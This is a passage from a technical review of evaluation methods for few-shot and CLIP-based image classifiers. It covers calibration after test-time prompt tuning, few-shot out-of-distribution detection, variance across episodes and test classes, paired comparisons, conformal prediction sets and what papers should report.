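Some methods adapt CLIP at test time, using only the unlabelled images they have to classify. This isn't few-shot learning, but it shows how adaptation can raise accuracy while making the model's confidence unreliable. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), for example, makes several altered copies of a test image, keeps those on which the model is most confident, and adjusts the prompt to make their average prediction more certain.

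Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, tested five such methods on the four ImageNet variants, with these averages:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, temperature fitted on source data | ECE, ZAEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 57.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| TPT | 59.8% | 12.1% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| TDA | 58.5% | 10.9% | 7.1% | 5.6% |
| TPS | 63.2% | 28.5% | 14.1% | 8.2% |
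| DPE | 63.9% | 22.4% | 10.8% | 6.7% |
| DLAE | 64.1% | 21.5% | 10.3% | 6.7% |

Every method improves accuracy but at least doubles ECE. Most of the increase in ECE can occur without any change in the predicted classes. On ImageNet-A, TPT leaves the predicted class unchanged for 83% of the images. Accuracy on those images is therefore unchanged too, but average confidence rises by 12.9 points and ECE by 10.5.

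ZAEC, the correction proposed by Jiang and colleagues, compares each prediction with that of untuned CLIP. If adaptation has lowered the entropy of the probabilities, ZAEC raises the temperature for that image until the entropy returns to untuned CLIP's level. Otherwise it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The correction needs no labels and doesn't change the predicted class.

A temperature fitted on source data improves calibration on average but can make it much worse under a particular shift. On artistic renditions, this temperature raised TDA's ECE from 1.5% to 11.0%. ZAEC instead fails when untuned CLIP is underconfident. On Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects, DPE had lowered ECE from 5.1% to 1.7% by raising confidence, and ZAEC then increased ECE to 5.4%.

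Jiang and colleagues also report NLL for two methods, averaged over ImageNet and its variants. For TPT, ZAEC cuts ECE from 11.6% to 5.2% but NLL only from 1.67 to 1.60, equivalent to a rise in the geometric mean probability of the true class from 0.19 to 0.20. Although ECE falls by more than half, most of TPT's NLL must come from something other than the overconfidence that ZAEC removes.

*Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Jang, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) combined few-shot and test-time tuning by starting TPT from prompts learned on labelled examples. Averaged over ten datasets, ECE was 11.7% when TPT started from the words "a photo of a", 18.4% from a CoOp prompt and 6.9% from a MaPLe prompt. Few-shot tuning can therefore improve or worsen calibration after TPT, depending on the few-shot method.

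Their remedy, FPP, prepares the starting prompt in advance so that small random changes to it hardly affect the text vectors. It needs no images, and it lowered the three ECEs to 4.1%, 5.7% and 4.1%. On the ImageNet variants, TPT with FPP averaged 4.6%, slightly below untuned CLIP's 5.0%. Compared with untuned CLIP, ECE fell from 5.0% to 2.6% on sketches but rose from 3.6% to 7.1% on artistic renditions.

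### Detecting unfamiliar images from a few examples

In few-shot OOD detection with a pretrained model, the known classes stay fixed instead of changing with every episode. *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Easwaran and Genest, 2025) defines the task as training on K labelled images per known class, with no OOD images, and then testing on the complete test set. In one comparison, the known classes are ImageNet's 1,000 classes and the OOD images are scene photographs from the SUN dataset. These photographs differ from ImageNet in appearance as well as class, so the task is closer to telling datasets apart than to detecting a new class among similar ones. Papers on this task usually report AUROC and the false-positive rate at 95% recall, which measure how well a model ranks images but not whether its confidence in an answer is justified.

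Their method, AMCN, uses text in place of the missing OOD images. It learns prompts for the known classes and for classes outside them. Some of these outside prompts contain class names from other datasets, and others replace the name with a learned vector. Training pulls images towards the prompts of their own class and pushes them away from the outside prompts.

The borrowed names give the detector prior information about what the test may contain. If the names include "chair" and the test contains chairs, the detector has an advantage over one that uses only the known classes. A fair comparison would give every method the same list of names, or check that the list doesn't overlap with the test classes.

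AMCN also sets a separate threshold for each class, because photographs of some classes vary more than others. It computes a score for each of the K training images and combines the mean μ and standard deviation s of these scores into the threshold λμ + (1 − λ)s, where λ is a chosen weight. Having too few images made estimated covariances fail in small episodes, and it also makes s unreliable, although one number per class is much easier to estimate than a whole matrix. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, s is typically off by about 18% with 16 images and 41% with four, and it can't be computed from one image because its formula would divide by zero.

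The scores also depend on a running average over images the detector has classified as unfamiliar. Fang and colleagues say in one passage that this average updates during inference and in another that it stays fixed. If it updates, each decision depends on earlier test images, and AMCN belongs with the transductive methods in a comparison.

### From small networks to large ones

Tuning CLIP on ordinary photographs and testing it on sketches resembles the corruption tests with a clean support set, since only the queries have shifted. But MaPLe's ECE is below 4% on every ImageNet variant, while the small prototypical network had an ECE of 32.5% on corrupted photographs. Pretraining probably explains most of this difference, because untuned CLIP is already fairly well calibrated on most of the variants. CLIP's captioned training images also probably included many sketches and artworks, so these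 variants may be less of a shift for CLIP than blur or noise is for a small network.

Prototypical networks can be overconfident partly because the gap between their logits can grow without limit far from the prototypes. CLIP's logits depend on angles and always lie between −τ and τ, so the gap between them is limited. A large τ still allows confidence close to 100%, but larger image features alone can't increase the confidence.

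Labelled examples from the new domain help both kinds of model. The prototypical network was well calibrated on birds when its support set contained birds. Similarly, MaPLe's ECE was 3.4% on the satellite classes used in tuning, compared with 8.4% for untuned CLIP. But on new satellite classes, MaPLe's ECE was 11.7% and untuned CLIP's was 9.1%, so the benefit for a large model may be limited to the classes that the examples cover.

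All four studies of a tuned CLIP's calibration use natural shifts, so it is still unknown how the model behaves on blurred or noisy queries. The two prompt-tuning studies measure calibration only with ECE, MCE and a variant of ECE with adaptive bins. An ECE of 2% or 3% rules out large average overconfidence, but a model with that ECE can still make a few confident mistakes, which NLL would penalise heavily.

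## Comparing methods and reporting the result

A classifier's scores change if we draw different episodes, retrain the network from another random seed, or test on fog instead of noise. Before concluding that one method beats another, we need to know which of these changes could have produced the difference in their scores.

### Where the variation comes from

Scores vary between episodes because some support sets are more helpful than others and some classes are easier to tell apart. Averaging over more episodes reduces the effect of this variation and takes little extra compute.

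The training seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training episodes. Testing one trained network, even on a million episodes, can't show how another training run would have turned out. *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* therefore gives intervals over five training runs. In its 1-shot comparison of standard training with training on artificial domains, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy was ±0.10 points on birds and ±1.25 points on satellite images. A one-point lead from a single run would therefore be convincing evidence on birds but very weak evidence on satellite images.

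Tuning can matter even more. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) adapted one pretrained network to 1-shot tasks with nine combinations of training settings. Accuracy ranged from 42.5% to 71.0% on satellite images, but only from 60.5% to 61.9% on aircraft. Cross-validation on the few labelled examples couldn't find good settings. In *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, Setlur, Li and Smith found that separate validation classes don't reliably identify the best version of a model either. On one dataset, the version that did best on the validation classes had test accuracy 0.7 to 1.2 points lower than the best version available. The methods being compared often differed by less than 1.5 points.

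Corruption types and severities are different because the researcher chooses them. Severity 5 is harder than severity 1 however often we repeat the test.

### What a plus-minus figure describes

Willette and colleagues report the prototypical network's accuracy as 99.65 ± 0.02 on clean 5-way 5-shot Omniglot episodes and 60.91 ± 19.13 on Omniglot-C. The paper doesn't define the ±, but on Omniglot-C it appears to be the standard deviation across severity levels rather than the uncertainty in the average. For the rank-1 version of ProtoMahalanobis, the accuracies at the six severities have a standard deviation of 19.3 points, and the main table gives ±19.55. For ECE, the standard deviation is 2.8 and the table gives ±2.87.

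The ± on corrupted images therefore describes how much results vary across severities, not how precisely the experiment measured the average. Running ten times as many episodes would barely change it, while dropping the clean images would reduce it sharply.

Suppose two methods have these ECEs, in percent, at the five severities:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
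| Method A | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 21 ± 14.3 |
| Method B | 4 | 8 | 17 | 26 | 35 | 18 ± 12.7 |
| A minus B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 ± 1.6 |

Method B has the lower ECE at every severity, even though its range (5.3 to 30.7) overlaps almost completely with the other method's (6.7 to 35.3). Checking only for overlap would miss this difference. Severity raises both methods' errors, and subtracting one method's ECE from the other's at each severity removes most of that shared rise.

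Method B's wins at all five severities are weaker evidence than five independent wins would be. The same two trained networks classify the same episodes at every severity, so one lucky training run could produce all five wins. Method B would have a 1/32 chance of winning all five against an equally good method only if the severities were independent tests. The remedy is to train each method several times and give an interval for the difference at each severity.

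### Pairing the episodes

The same subtraction works for episodes, provided both methods classify the same ones. If A and B are the two methods' scores on an episode, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

An episode that is hard for one method is usually hard for the other, so the covariance is positive and the difference in accuracy varies less than it would if each method had separate episodes. In *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.675 between two methods' accuracies on episodes of traffic signs. If both methods' accuracies vary equally, pairing at that correlation makes the interval for the difference 43% narrower. Getting the same interval without pairing would take about three times as many episodes. Of 135 comparisons, 57 were conclusive using separate intervals and 94 using paired episodes.

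NLL can be paired this way too, since each episode has its own average. Pooled ECE has no value for a single episode, so it needs a bootstrap. Each bootstrap draw takes 600 episodes at random, with repeats allowed, from the 600 saved ones, and gives the difference between the two methods' pooled ECEs on those episodes. After a thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences forms the interval. The same procedure works for a pooled AUPR.

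### Why intervals over episodes are too narrow

The usual confidence interval for an average over T episodes is ±1.96 standard deviations divided by √T. This assumes that the episodes are independent, but episodes drawn from the same benchmark reuse its images. MiniImageNet's 20 test classes contain 12,000 images, and a 5-way 5-shot episode with 15 queries per class uses 100 of them, so 600 episodes use each image five times on average. Running 60,000 episodes would make the interval ten times narrower with the same 12,000 images.

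Such an interval shows how much the score would change with new episodes from the same images. Most readers want to know how much it would change with new images. Lafargue and colleagues estimated this by never using an image twice, which leaves fewer but more independent episodes. These are accuracies for a simple classifier on CLIP's features:

| Test set | Images | 600 episodes that reuse images | No image used twice |
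|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 840 | 79.59 ± 0.52 | 84.00 ± 4.50 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | 75.79 ± 0.85 | 69.90 ± 5.59 |
| Omniglot | 13,180 | 90.55 ± 0.49 | 91.04 ± 0.89 |
| Quickdraw | 7.7 million | 75.79 ± 0.66 | 75.54 ± 0.36 |

On textures, the usual interval is almost nine times too narrow. On Omniglot, whose test set is about as large as miniImageNet's, it is a little over half as wide as it should be. Only the largest datasets reverse the order, because 600 episodes don't come close to using them up. (The paper's text gives the average ratio as 3.8 but says that the intervals with reuse are the larger ones, which its own table contradicts.)

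In one comparison on traffic signs, a method that was significantly better with reused images became significantly worse in the paired test. Lafargue and colleagues take this as a sign that a particular dataset can favour one method. The change in sampling must have caused the reversal, since pairing alone doesn't change the difference between the methods' averages. Under the new sampling, one method's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 74.9%, perhaps because classes with many images appeared more often.

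Using each image only once still doesn't add new classes. Setlur and colleagues took two trained models whose accuracies differed by 0.5 points over 120 classes and compared them on 20 of those classes chosen at random. They repeated this 100 times, using 20,000 episodes each time so that random variation between episodes was negligible. The worse model scored higher in 15% of the draws, and the better model's lead was more than twice its true size in 25%. If the differences are roughly normal, the choice of classes alone gives them a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.75 points. A lead of less than a point on miniImageNet's 20 test classes is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, even if the reported confidence interval is narrow.

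Using more test classes makes the comparison much more reliable. On a larger dataset, again with a true difference of 0.5 points in accuracy, the less accurate model scored higher in 20% of draws with 20 test classes and in none with 160. We found no equivalent figures for ECE, NLL or AUPR, but all three also depend on which classes the test includes.

### Rankings that change with the setting

Setlur and colleagues also compared four meta-learners in several settings. One dataset, Zappos, contains photographs of shoes, and each task is to recognise shoes with two particular attributes. The test tasks either come from the same distribution as the training tasks or use attributes that were not used in training. The ridge and SVM methods fit a standard linear classifier to the support features, and FO-MAML is MAML without second derivatives. All the tests are 5-shot, and the table gives accuracy.

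| Method | Shoes, same task distribution | Same, only 50 training tasks | Shoes, new attributes | MiniImageNet, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 86.6% | 77.7% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
| Ridge | 85.6% | 74.8% | 73.5% | 77.2% |
| SVM | 85.1% | 74.1% | 72.8% | 77.7% |
| FO-MAML | 80.1% | 69.9% | 68.1% | 76.0% |

The top three methods are in the opposite order on miniImageNet. The kind of data doesn't fully explain this, because the prototypical network also ranked first on new photographs of miniImageNet's training classes. The presence of a shift doesn't fully explain it either, because the prototypical network ranked first on new shoe attributes but below SVM on new image classes.

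Detection rankings are unstable too. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that no detector was best on all its benchmarks. In that study, the ranking depended more on the choice of unfamiliar classes than on image style, and hardly changed when the style shifted but the classes stayed the same.

A single benchmark table supports a claim about only one setting. Someone choosing a classifier for cameras that get dirty should look for a test with clean support images and corrupted queries, and give little weight to a higher score on new bird species. A claim of general robustness needs separate results for several kinds of shift.

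### Which measure should decide

Measures can also rank methods differently, as they did on MiniImageNet-C, so a researcher who chooses the measure after seeing the scores can often find one that favours a preferred method. It's better to choose the measure beforehand, based on the intended use.

| Use | Deciding measure | Worth checking as well |
|---|---|---|
| Answer above a probability threshold, otherwise defer | Average gain or loss at that threshold | ECE and the calibration of answers above the threshold |
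| Pass all the probabilities to another system | NLL | Brier score, especially if some labels are wrong |
| Reject unfamiliar inputs | AUPR at the expected share of unfamiliar inputs, or AUROC if that share is unknown | False alarms and misses at the chosen threshold |

ECE is the natural measure for a threshold on probability, but it counts errors at every confidence level, including those that never affect the decision. Suppose the earlier user answers only when the classifier's confidence is above 0.8. A classifier that assigns confidence 0.5 to half the queries and is right on 30% of them adds 0.10 to its ECE, but this doesn't affect the user because those queries go to a person. Another classifier assigns 0.85 to a tenth of the queries and is right on 65% of them, which adds only 0.02 to its ECE but loses the user an average of 0.75 points per answer. If the value of each outcome is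 known, computing the gain directly is safer.

NLL is the right measure when another system uses the classifier's probabilities, because a tiny probability for the true class can be hard for later evidence to correct. If a classifier gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.0001, a second test that favours it by 100 to 1 raises it only to about 1%.

### Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

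Instead of one class with a probability, a classifier can return a set of classes, such as "pug or Newfoundland", that contains the right one at a promised rate. This rate is the coverage. The usual method, conformal prediction, takes n labelled calibration examples and gives each a score for how badly its true label fits, for instance 1 minus the label's probability. For an error rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, with

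k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. The prediction set for a new query contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold. With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the new query comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 90. This guarantee holds even if the classifier's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor classifier produces large sets.

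A support set is too small to calibrate the conformal threshold. With 16 examples of a class and a target of 95%, k is 17, but there are only 16 scores, so the prediction set must include every label to guarantee coverage. *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2021) reports this result on 10-way 16-shot miniImageNet episodes, where the standard method returned all ten classes. The paper's method learns from other tasks to predict the threshold from the support set, then corrects the prediction on separate calibration tasks. It reached 95% coverage with 3.8 classes on average, and 90% with 2.85.

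This guarantee holds on average over tasks, so half the tasks could have 100% coverage and the other half 80%. A hospital has only its own task, which could be one of those with 80%. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Prediction Sets for Meta-Learning*, therefore choose a more cautious threshold, so that the error rate stays below 10% in at least 90% of new tasks, each with its own support set. Their method met this target on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet episodes, but the method of Fisch and colleagues did not. Calibrating their method required 500 tasks with 2,500 labelled images each, but a new task needs only its support set.

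Both guarantees assume that the new task comes from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, and distribution shift breaks this assumption. Park and colleagues tested corrupted photographs, but they drew the calibration and test tasks from the same pool of low-severity noise and distortion. Success on these tasks doesn't show what would happen with a corruption that no calibration task contained, such as fog. Even their miniImageNet test doesn't strictly meet the assumption, since all 500 calibration tasks come from the same 16 classes and the test tasks come from 20 others.

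When the assumption fails, ordinary classifiers can lose coverage. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), thresholds were set on clean ImageNet photographs, and coverage fell further below the 90% target as corruption grew more severe. Methods that allow for a limited amount of shift held up better but produced larger sets, and they also degraded as the shift exceeded that limit. According to *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new domain restored coverage, but few-shot users rarely have that many.

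Average coverage can also look acceptable while some classes have almost none. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, set thresholds for CLIP and two similar models on ImageNet photographs and tested them on sketches. Average coverage was about 86% against a target of 90%, but 10% to 12% of classes were below 70%, and the worst class had 0%. None of the diagnostics they computed on the original photographs identified the classes that would fail. Raising CLIP's target to 99.9% increased coverage of its worst class to only 31%, and the prediction sets then contained 453 of the 1,000 classes.

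Prediction sets are a good alternative when new tasks resemble the calibration tasks. Under shift, their coverage needs testing by shift severity and by class, as calibration does, and always together with set size. Queries from unseen classes still need a separate detector.

### What to report

Other researchers can reproduce and compare the numbers only if a paper states:

- **Episodes:** the class split, N, K, the queries per class, the number of episodes and whether they reuse images.
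- **Shift:** which images it affects, the corruption types and severities, the image size, and whether averages include clean images.
- **Model:** the network, its pretraining data, the batch normalisation, and whether predictions depend on other queries.
- **Tuning:** the data used to choose settings and fit the temperature, with scores before and after temperature scaling.
- **ECE and NLL:** the type and number of bins, whether ECE pools episodes, and any clipping of probabilities.
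- **Detection:** the OOD score, the positive class, its share of the queries, and how the program computes the area.
- **Uncertainty:** whether each ± is a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95% interval, and whether it covers episodes, training runs or corruptions.
- **Stored results:** the logits, true class, episode number and corruption for every query, so that others can recompute the scores and make paired comparisons.
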